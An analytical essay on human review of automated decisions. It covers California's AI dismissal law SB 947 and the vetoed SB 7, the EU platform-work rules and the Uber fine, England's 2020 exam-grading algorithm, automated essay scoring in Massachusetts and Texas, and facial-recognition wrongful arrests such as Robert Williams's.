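California's legislature first tried to regulate the use of AI in discipline and dismissal with Senate Bill 7 (SB 7), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 13 October 2025. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker or to deactivate a worker's account. App companies usually dismiss drivers and couriers by deactivating their accounts. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill* describes the bill's human oversight requirement as also covering hiring, but Newsom's summary of the ban does not mention hiring.

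The California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) records Newsom's three reasons for the veto. He objected that the bill required notices from any business using "even the most innocuous tools". He considered some restrictions too broad, especially a ban on using customer ratings as the main input. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked first, since they would partly cover the same decisions.

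The first two objections were fair, because a duty to announce every minor tool would produce notices that nobody reads, and customer ratings can be informative even though some customers are prejudiced. The third was weaker, because Newsom described the privacy regulations as helping workers understand how the technology used their data, which is different from requiring a person to check a dismissal.

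Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, returned in 2026 with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Newsom signed it on 30 September.

| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that may not rest solely on software | Discipline, termination, deactivation | Discipline, termination |
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice to workers | Before the employer uses the software, and after a decision based mainly on it | Only with a decision based mainly on it |
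| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the main input | No specific limit |

Legislators also narrowed SB 947 before passing it. The May version still included deactivation, according to a Senate analysis (California Legislature, 2026), and in June a legal article on Mondaq described the bill as covering contractors. The bill originally banned software that tries to predict employees' behaviour, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings and 90-day notice* (2026). The final act forbids only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights, such as joining a union, and penalising them for it.

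### What the act requires

The act takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to private and public employers, including cities and school districts. A city that wants to dismiss a police officer mainly because of a software score must therefore follow it. The definition of an automated decision system covers AI and statistical software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, but not calculators or databases.

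An employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the software. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a packer because she works too slowly:

- If the employer simply carries out the recommendation, it has relied solely on the software and broken the law.
- If the recommendation is the primary reason for dismissing her, a person must first corroborate the decision.
- If the employer dismisses her mainly for hitting a colleague and mentions her speed as a minor point, it owes her neither corroboration nor notice.

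The act does not define "primarily", so the line between the last two cases will cause disputes.

To corroborate a decision, the reviewer must use either the "data that was collected or used to produce" the output or other relevant information. The act's examples of other information are managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision. Unlike the Colorado statute, the act does not require the reviewer to have any training.

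When the employer announces the decision, it must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The notice must name someone she can contact. She can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the software used, but the act gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. Colorado's statute requires human review only after the decision, and only on request. A worker would be better off with both, because the reviewer can stop an obvious mistake before she loses her pay, and she can then point out what the reviewer missed.

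California's Labor Commissioner can investigate violations, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can sue too, but the act does not expressly give workers that right. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can add punitive damages and legal fees. If each of Amazon's 300 Baltimore dismissals had been one violation, the civil penalty would have totaled $150,000, which is small for a company of its size.

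The rule on the burden of proof may matter more. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it complied with the act. Colorado's presumption of material influence has a similar effect. But someone must first show that the employer used software, and a worker receives a notice only if her employer accepts that it relied primarily on the output. The rule is also carelessly worded. It shifts the burden for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a remnant of an earlier draft, so an employer could argue that it does not apply to an ordinary dismissal.

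### Decisions the act leaves out

The largest omission is hiring, but the duties to corroborate and give notice also do not cover promotion, pay, scheduling, task assignment or performance ratings, unless one of these amounts to discipline. An employer that cuts a worker's hours from forty a week to ten because of a software score could argue that it has neither disciplined nor dismissed her, even though she has lost three quarters of her income.

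It is less clear whether the act covers layoffs, because it does not define "termination decision". If software chooses which 50 of 400 employees must leave, each of the 50 has arguably received one. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 951, the same day. It requires employers to include information about AI in the advance notice of a mass layoff if AI wholly or substantially caused the layoff, but it does not require anyone to check the choice of employees to lay off.

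The act probably excludes independent contractors too. It defines "employ" broadly, as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so it may protect some workers misclassified as contractors. But genuinely self-employed drivers and couriers seem to have lost the protection that earlier drafts offered them, though they are among the workers most likely to lose their income through software alone. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, but they suggest that reviewing a deactivation often changes the result.

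### The EU rule for platform workers

The EU started with the group that California left out, people who work through apps such as Uber, who number about 43 million in the EU. Under its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, only a human being may decide to suspend or fire them, as Simet and Bacciarelli summarise it. The European Commission also lists the rights to human review of significant decisions and to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

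The directive is stricter than SB 947 in one respect, because it requires a person to make the decision, while SB 947 lets software supply the primary reason for a dismissal if a person corroborates it. But this requirement does not by itself ensure that the person looks at any evidence, since a manager who approves forty suspensions in ten minutes has still formally decided each one.

The directive also depends on national legislation, and most governments are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented it by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already met some of its requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark,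 that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law.

Until those governments act, platform workers must rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation's limits on purely automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under that regulation. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL.

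Uber plans to appeal. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The case shows that a ban on purely automated decisions can have serious consequences for a company, but also that this protection is slow and narrow. More than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group in 2020, and the fine came six years later. The fine was based on the complete absence of a person from the decisions, so a platform could try to avoid a similar fine by having an employee click "confirm".

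### Does checking the same data add anything?

California's duty to corroborate is meant to prevent that kind of empty approval, but the act lets the reviewer check a score against the same monitoring data that produced it.

Suppose a program recommends dismissing a packer because she spent 110 minutes away from her station last week. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds 110 minutes without a scan and approves the dismissal. This check could catch an error if the program had added up the minutes wrongly or used another worker's log. But the log can't show that the conveyor had jammed, that the scanner's battery had died or that a supervisor had sent the packer to help in another aisle. In each of these cases, the dismissal would be unjust even though the program's total matched the log.

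The original data can reveal a faulty calculation, so the criticism is overstated if it means that such a review is worthless. But it is right about the errors that matter most, because the reviewer needs evidence from another source to find out whether the measurement reflects what the worker actually did.

McNerney's first version seems to have aimed at this. His office promised "independent verification" in the press release *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, the office's release on the bill's final passage, omits the word "independent". A court could still read the ban on sole reliance as requiring some outside evidence, but the express permission to use the same data makes that reading difficult.

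Evidence from a different document may still depend on the software's output. A supervisor who sees a productivity ranking every morning may write an evaluation that mostly repeats it. The hiring experiment in which participants reproduced the software's bias gives some reason to expect this. Notes the supervisor wrote before the program flagged the worker would be better evidence, as would an account of what the worker was doing during the missing minutes.

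The worker is usually the best source, but the act does not require anyone to ask her. According to KUOW, Amazon's managers asked workers about absences during their rounds, before a warning went out. In that respect their check was better than the minimum California will require, although the dismissal that followed was automatic. A stronger standard would require the reviewer to hear from the worker, consult at least one source independent of the monitoring system, and record the findings.

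### The employers' case against the law

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua. Business groups and their allies had made a broader case against SB 7 the year before. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, state senator Choi (2025) complained that the bill regulated low-risk tools and decisions in which a person already took part. The chamber called the bill's approach "sweeping" and asked for a targeted one (CalChamber, 2025).

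SB 947 addresses much of this criticism. It requires no notice for tools that only draw up work schedules. Employers that give notice under the act don't have to give a substantially similar notice under most other state laws. Unions and employers can also agree to opt out if their contract protects workers from algorithmic management in another way. Choi's point about decisions that already involve a person is weak, because a person can take part without checking anything.

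Employers could also argue that software applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a manager may spare friends and dismiss people he dislikes. The European Commission's hiring experiment showed that this risk is real. SB 947 does not remove it, because the act restricts only the use of software against a worker and leaves a manager free to spare a friend whom the software flagged. An employer that wants consistent treatment can ask managers to record why they spare someone as well as why they dismiss someone.

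The cost objection is stronger for warnings than for dismissals. A written warning is probably a disciplinary decision, and a large warehouse may issue many warnings for every person it dismisses. If a site issued 3,000 warnings a year and each took fifteen minutes to check, the checks would take 750 hours of a manager's time. A legislator could reasonably allow a shorter check for a first warning than for a dismissal, but could not reasonably remove the check, because the warnings become the grounds for the dismissal. A manager who asks about a gap in the scanner log the same afternoon can still inspect the conveyor, while someone who reviews the dismissal three months later has little to examine except the log.

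## Grading and exams: England's 2020 results and today's automated markers

A school can usually check a machine's mark more easily than an employer can check a productivity score, because another person can re-mark the pupil's script. In the summer of 2020, England had no exam scripts to re-mark because the government had cancelled exams in response to the coronavirus. These included A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use to select students.

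Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers rank pupils more accurately than they forecast grades, and their forecasts tend to be generous. Awarding the teachers' grades unchanged would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils with stricter teachers. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to adjust the grades.

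### How the model worked

For each subject at each school, the model predicted what share of the class would achieve a given grade or better:

predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's recent pupils in the subject who achieved that grade or better.
- p is the share that national data would have predicted for those earlier pupils, given their results in previous exams (for A-levels, the GCSEs that pupils take at 16).
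- q is the same prediction for the 2020 class.
- r is the proportion of pupils with known earlier results, using the lower of the past and current figures.

Ofqual gives the example of a class of 35 at a school where 42.7% of earlier pupils had achieved at least a B. National data predicted 38.3% for those earlier pupils and 43.7% for the 2020 class, so the 2020 class looked stronger. With r at 0.89, the predicted share was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%. The 17 pupils whom the teachers had ranked highest therefore got at least a B. The model also predicted that about 3% would fail, so the pupil ranked 35th failed. Neither result depended on the teachers' own grades. A final national adjustment could then change the grades of pupils close to a grade boundary.

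Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. It measured class size by averaging current and past entries in a way that kept the result low if either number was small. If this average was below 5, pupils kept their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the model's prediction, and above 15 it used the prediction alone.

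### An able pupil at a weak school

Suppose Amina is one of 20 pupils taking a subject at a school where none of the last 60 got an A or A*. Her teacher ranks her first and gives her an A*. Her GCSEs put her in the top tenth nationally, and her classmates' earlier results are all known. The class resembles earlier ones, except that Amina takes the place of a pupil from the sixth tenth.

In Ofqual's example of a national table, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth achieved an A* and 78.6% achieved at least an A. For the sixth tenth, the figures were 0.2% and 3.8%. Having Amina in the class therefore raises the predicted share of A*s from zero to about 1.8% of the class, or a third of a pupil, which rounds to none. The predicted share of A or better rises to about 3.7%, or three quarters of a pupil, which rounds to one, so Amina gets an A.

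The same pupil, with the same GCSEs and rank, would have kept her A* at a school where one pupil in ten usually achieved one. Her own record counted only as one-twentieth of her class's record.

Correspondence published by Schools Week (2021) includes a warning, sent before the results, that the method would judge pupils on their schools' records and harm schools that were improving. Ofqual (2020) explained the general method to schools in advance but withheld the precise details until results day, which made the method harder for outsiders to test.

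### Who lost, who gained and why the results lasted four days

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000 of them, mostly by one grade. It had raised 2.2%. Results still improved on 2019 overall, but much more at independent (fee-paying) schools than elsewhere:

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in percentage points |
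|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

The rule on small classes is the most likely reason. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough pupils to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of As and A*s was almost 20 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, only 8% of schools had classes that small, and the share was half a point above the prediction. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes, so they kept their teachers' generous grades more often. The rule was statistically sound, but it made a pupil's protection from the model depend on class size.

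Ofqual defended the model's accuracy. In tests on 2019 data, more than 90% of pupils came within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the tests assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, and Amina's lost A* counts as a success under the "within one grade" measure. Ofqual also found no evidence of bias against demographic groups, but the model could still have been unfair to exceptional pupils within each group.

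Many pupils had lost university places, and pupils protested. On 17 August Ofqual withdrew the model's results, and its chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged that they had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. This ended the injustice to Amina by accepting the teachers' generous and uneven grades, which the model was meant to correct.

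### Was it AI, and could a reviewer have repaired it?

The model might not count as AI under the EU's definition, even if EU law applied in England, because Ofqual specified every step of the calculation and the national table was only a tally of earlier pupils' results. Colorado's broader definition, which covers many older programs that classify people, fits the model better. A law limited to AI could therefore exclude a system that graded pupils across a whole country while covering a chatbot that marks essays for one teacher.

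A right to individual review would have helped if an exam board had used the wrong data, but it would have done little for Amina, because a reviewer who checked the calculation would have found it correct. The reviewer could have looked at her mock exams and coursework instead, but that would have repeated her teacher's judgement, and Ofqual had adopted the model because such judgements varied between schools. There were also too many cases to review in the few weeks before university terms started. At half an hour each, the 281,000 lowered grades would have taken about 140,000 hours.

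Thousands of teachers ranked their pupils, but none of them could change a grade that was plainly wrong. Effective human oversight required someone who, before results day, could examine how the model treated strong pupils at schools with weak records and had the authority to stop it. Officials stopped using the model only after pupils had found the fault.

### Why the EU covers education

Recital 56 of the AI Act says that AI in education can shape a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living. It also says that badly designed or used systems can be particularly intrusive, violate the right to education and perpetuate discrimination. The 2020 results support the first concern, since a single grade can determine which university admits a student.

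Annex III lists four uses in education. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each:

- Admission and assignment, such as assigning children to schools by address and siblings, or deciding who qualifies for a scholarship.
- Evaluating learning outcomes, such as marking exams.
- Assessing the appropriate level of education, such as choosing between a beginners' and an advanced class or recommending a special education programme.
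- Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

For learning outcomes, the guidelines cover only summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification. A program that marks a history test worth 20% of the final grade is high-risk, even if the teacher confirms every mark. Formative assessment, which is meant only to help the pupil improve, is not covered, so a program that corrects a pupil's accent as she reads French aloud is not high-risk as long as nobody uses its output to grade her.

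The classification therefore depends partly on how teachers are expected to use the output. The Commission describes a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback and produces a report after each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they decide grades.

The line is sensible, because a trained overseer doesn't need to check every corrected vowel. But it leaves out effects that build up slowly. Software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises is not normally classed as high-risk, even though a pupil who gets easy exercises all year may reach the exam without having practised hard ones.

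### Exam monitoring and false accusations

Exam monitoring software may track a student's face, keystrokes and screen. A false alarm can harm her more than a wrong mark, because she may have to show at a disciplinary hearing that she did not cheat.

False alarms can also outnumber correct ones even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 500 students sit an online exam and five of them cheat. Software that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag about 14 students, ten of them innocent. A reviewer who watches the recordings may be able to clear most of the ten, for example by noticing that a student looked away because someone had entered the room. She is less likely to look for such explanations if she assumes the software is usually right.

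One of the Commission's examples of a system exempt under the filter looks wrong. In the example, a person supervising an online test suspects a student of cheating and uses AI to confirm or deny the suspicion. The guidelines treat this as improving a completed human activity, but a suspicion is not a completed decision, and someone who already suspects a student is badly placed to question a report that confirms the suspicion. The program also compares the student's behaviour with known patterns of cheating, which looks like profiling and would therefore rule out the exemption.

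The entry covers only supervised tests. It excludes software that checks homework and essays for plagiarism and, by the same reasoning, software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote an essay. The omission matters because an accusation over coursework can be just as damaging, and a reviewer may have less evidence. An AI detector may give only a probability, without the copied passage that a plagiarism checker can show, so the teacher needs other evidence, such as the student's drafts or a conversation about the essay.

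Universities also have to specify which uses of AI they forbid. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite a survey in which 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. So even a correct finding that a student used AI would not prove that she cheated.

### Essay scoring in Massachusetts and Texas

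Some American states use software to mark essays in their standardised tests. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), describes how people first score thousands of essays, which the department then uses to set up the software. In grades 3 to 8, the software scores every essay and people check 10% of them. In grade 10, both the software and a person score every essay.

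Massachusetts tested the software before relying on it. A 2019 report to the state's Board of Elementary and Secondary Education describes a pilot in which the software's scores agreed very closely with those of expert scorers, followed by a larger trial on nearly 400,000 answers.

In 2025 a technical fault nevertheless produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some scores did not match the essays. One essay had received zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent re-marked it as a six. The state's contractor then rescored the affected essays.

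The state learned of the fault from a school district, even though people were already checking 10% of the essays. A random 10% would have included about 140 of the affected essays among 75,000, or roughly one in 540, which is easy to miss among the ordinary disagreements between markers. Sampling can show whether software is accurate on average, but it is poor at finding a rare, severe error. Having a person check every zero would have caught the worst Lowell score with far less work than marking everything twice.

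Texas has used automated scoring since December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore written answers in the state's reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026. People rescored the answers and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

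These figures do not show that the software marks worse than people do. Computers had given 58% of the scores that rose, and people the other 42%. If computers score about three quarters of the answers, 58% is a smaller share than one would expect. But schools choose which scores to challenge, so the comparison is weak. The changes affected less than 0.5% of written answers in tests that 3.2 million pupils took, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026).

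The director of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed the rise in requests to growing awareness among school districts. Many wrong scores probably stood in earlier years because nobody asked for a review. Districts also have their own reasons to ask, since rescoring raised the official ratings of 11 districts and schools (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*). A pupil whose score doesn't affect her school's rating may have nobody to request a review on her behalf.

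The state says that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. That is about $5 or $6 for each pupil who took a reading test, which is not prohibitive. But people made many of the errors that the rescoring corrected, so replacing the software with a single human marker would not solve the problem.

### Language models as markers

The Texas software is not a chatbot, but some teachers now mark work with general-purpose language models. How well these models perform depends heavily on the task.

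In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to mark 60 handwritten midterm exams from a Saudi computer graphics course in about 45 minutes. On the 20 exams used for comparison, its totals differed from the lecturer's by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. It did worst on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the student had not understood the idea. AlGhamdi, who was both the lecturer and the only human marker, concluded that the system was not ready to replace an instructor's judgement in borderline cases.

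Essays are harder for automated markers. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and measured agreement with the official marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This measure penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones, as *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) explains. The best result was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three.

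All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, their combined marks were about 12 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and about 12 too low for first-class work. As a result, the weakest students might not learn that they need help, and the strongest could miss the top degree class.

A second model would not be a good second marker, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, more than three times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Neither giving the models the full marking criteria nor telling them to avoid bunching their marks improved any model's accuracy. Their marks also tracked surface features of the writing, such as vocabulary and readability, more closely than human marks did.

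Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In an earlier study that Corsi and colleagues cite, two people independently marked the same university exam answers, and their marks correlated at only 0.47 to 0.72. The best model's correlation at Cambridge was 0.67. Newer models may do better, but a university that wants to use one should test it on its own students' work, including the weakest and strongest.

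There is less evidence about what teachers do when they see a suggested grade. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers described checking and revising the AI's output, and one maths teacher said she would have to redo comments unlike her own. Like the interviews with recruiters, these are self-reports, so they do not show how many wrong grades teachers catch.

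It is safer for the teacher to mark first. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compared human and GPT marks on 70 handwritten exams, with the aim of using AI to detect inconsistent marking. The software's suggestion cannot sway a teacher who has already marked a script. She can then reread the scripts where the two marks differ widely, though this arrangement saves her no time.

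Letting software mark first may save less work than expected. AlGhamdi describes a calculus exam in Zürich where researchers sent answers with uncertain machine marks to human markers. The remaining machine marks agreed more closely with human marks, but people still had to mark about 70% of the items.

### How little US law covers grading

The federal memorandum omits education from its list and would bind few schools anyway. Colorado's statute probably covers entrance exam scoring but may not cover ordinary marks. California's No Robo Bosses Act protects teachers whose employers want to dismiss them because of a software score, but it does not protect pupils whose work is scored by software. The federal student records law lets families ask schools to correct inaccurate records, but the Education Department does not treat it as a way to dispute a teacher's judgement of a pupil's work.

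None of these laws requires Massachusetts to check 10% of its essays or Texas to review a quarter of its scores. In an EU country, software that scored such tests would probably be high-risk under the AI Act if the results affected pupils' progress. From December 2027, a school authority that started using such software would have to assign trained people to oversee it, though the Act does not specify how many essays they must read.

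## Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Someone the police misidentify may spend a night in jail before learning of the mistake. This happened to Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, in January 2020, after a facial recognition search led police to him. Good Morning America called it the first known case of its kind in the United States, but at least two similar arrests from 2019 later came to light.

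Williams's case is unusually well documented because he sued the city, and his lawyers obtained police records and sworn testimony.

### From a blurred image to an arrest

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras recorded him for two minutes, mostly from behind, and showed his face only from above, shadowed by the cap. Five months later a detective asked the police department's Crime Intelligence Unit for a face search, and the unit forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police.

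*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), written for Williams's side, describes a search of a database of about 49 million images, including driving licence and arrest photographs. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. Williams was ninth on one list and absent from the other. The matching photograph came from his expired licence. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the database.

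A state police examiner picked Williams from the list, and the state sent his name to Detroit as an investigative lead. A detective then put his current licence photograph in a line-up with five others. A security consultant who had seen the thief only in the footage viewed the line-up and chose Williams.

Police arrested him in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, describes the next day in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Officers showed him the image of the thief, and he held it next to his face. They realised he was the wrong man but said they had no authority to release him, so he waited about eight more hours. He spent about 30 hours in custody in total, and prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

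### Eight people who did not stop it

At least eight people handled the match, or evidence based on it, before the arrest. The details below come from King and the complaint. Detroit settled the case without admitting liability.

| Person | What he or she did | Why the error survived |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | Compared the thief's face with the candidates | She rated the image "poor" and could not see the hairline, ears, eyebrows or jaw properly |
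| State police supervisor | Approved her choice | The approval came four minutes after the request |
| Crime Intelligence employee | Passed the lead to a detective | Nobody in the unit compared the faces again |
| Detective | Arranged the line-up and requested a warrant | He did not check where Williams had been during the theft |
| Security consultant | Picked Williams | She had watched the same poor footage |
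| Sergeant | Signed the warrant request | He worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience |
| Prosecutor | Authorised the request | The detective did not supply the footage or disclose that the consultant was not an eyewitness |
| Magistrate | Issued the warrant | The same information was missing |

A ninth reviewer of the same kind would probably not have helped, because most of the first eight either looked at the same image or relied on somebody who had. The detective could have looked for other evidence. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and a salesperson who had spoken to the thief in person never viewed the line-up.

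Poor training made this worse. *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023), also written for Williams's side, found that Detroit had not required formal training for new detectives, even on line-ups or the evidence needed for an arrest. The detective testified that he still believed he had acted appropriately.

The state police had also warned Detroit, in bold capitals at the top of their report, that the result was not probable cause, the level of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest (PBS). After the case became public, a police spokesperson said the department "does not make arrests based solely on facial recognition", and pointed to the video review, interviews and line-up. This was narrowly true, which is why a rule against relying solely on a match can fail to protect anyone.

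### Why a face search returns look-alikes

King explains that face search software finds the face in a suspect's photograph and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. The software compares this with the stored template of every photograph in the database, gives each comparison a similarity score and ranks the results. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that two photographs show the same person, so a face search does not establish who someone is.

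Some systems return only candidates above a minimum score, but Michigan's algorithms returned either 243 candidates or none. A long list therefore did not mean that the software had found many good matches. If the thief is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

Searching a larger database also tends to produce more false matches. If software wrongly found a strong resemblance in one comparison in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would produce about 49 innocent look-alikes.

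The examiner then chooses among the candidates. In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner in Williams's case said that she compares details such as the eyelids, the tip of the nose and the edges of the lips. She usually looks at the top 25 candidates when the image is clear and up to 150 when it is poor. She writes a report only on comparisons that produce a lead, so later reviewers have no record of how closely the rejected candidates resembled the suspect.

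### Why a line-up does not confirm the match

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion that police formed for some other reason. If they suspect an innocent man because his car was near the scene, a witness who guesses will choose him from six photographs about one time in six, and a witness who remembers the culprit well will probably reject all six.

If police found the suspect through a face search, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit. A witness with a good memory may be more likely to pick him than one who guesses, since he resembles the culprit more than the other five people in it do. The witness's choice and the software's match are both evidence of the same resemblance. Phone records placing him near the scene would be independent evidence, because they do not depend on his face.

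Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a face search tainted a line-up. In one case, police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, in August 2024 after a restaurant employee picked him from a line-up. He was suspected of trying to lure a child at the restaurant, which was more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a "regular", or that a search of licence plate records had found no record of Dillon's car nearby.

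### How well people match faces

Matching unfamiliar faces is difficult even without a misleading line-up. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of similar faces that software had selected from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training and selection seem to help more than practice alone.

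*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) found a similar advantage. On difficult pairs of photographs, the median examiner scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the median student scored 0.68. But the examiners had three months and could use their usual tools, conditions very different from those of a four-minute approval. Combining several people's judgements also improved accuracy, and one examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined.

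Those gains depend on each person judging separately. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces along with an earlier decision about whether each pair matched. Seeing that decision shifted the volunteers' own judgements towards it. A supervisor who receives a pair of photographs already labelled as a likely match is in much the same position.

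In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) describe trials they observed in which cameras scanned crowds for people on a watchlist. The software produced 42 matches that could be assessed. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, so their checks did some good, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. The numbers are small, the software is now old, and officers in a crowd have only moments to decide. Still, they could correct each mistake by asking for identification, whereas nobody questioned Williams until he was in custody.

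Michigan State Police give their examiners at least 40 hours of training, and the examiner in Williams's case had also taken courses from the FBI and a private company. Her training could not make up for the details missing from the image.

### Fifteen known arrests, and probably more

The most recent published count of people wrongfully arrested is 15, from the ACLU's June 2026 statement on Dillon's lawsuit. It was out of date by November because it included nobody arrested by police in Kentucky, where Alain Vizcay Osorio is now suing over a 2024 arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him after he showed that he had not been at the bank where someone presented a fraudulent cheque.

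These are only the cases that became public. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight wrongful arrests, and notes that limited disclosure requirements hide the full extent. Defendants may never learn that a face search led police to them. The known total rose from eight to 15 in about 17 months, partly because some earlier cases were discovered late. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother unrelated to the Detroit case, was added to the list in April 2026, nearly five years after her arrest.

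The count comes from an organisation that represents several of the people counted, and police dispute some cases. Biometric Update reports that a New York police spokesman denied that the department had made false arrests based on facial recognition matches. It also reports that nine of the first ten people on the public list were Black. This is consistent with tests in which many algorithms produced more false matches for Black faces, but there are too few cases to measure the difference in risk. The count also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because there is no national record of how many searches police run or how many arrests follow.

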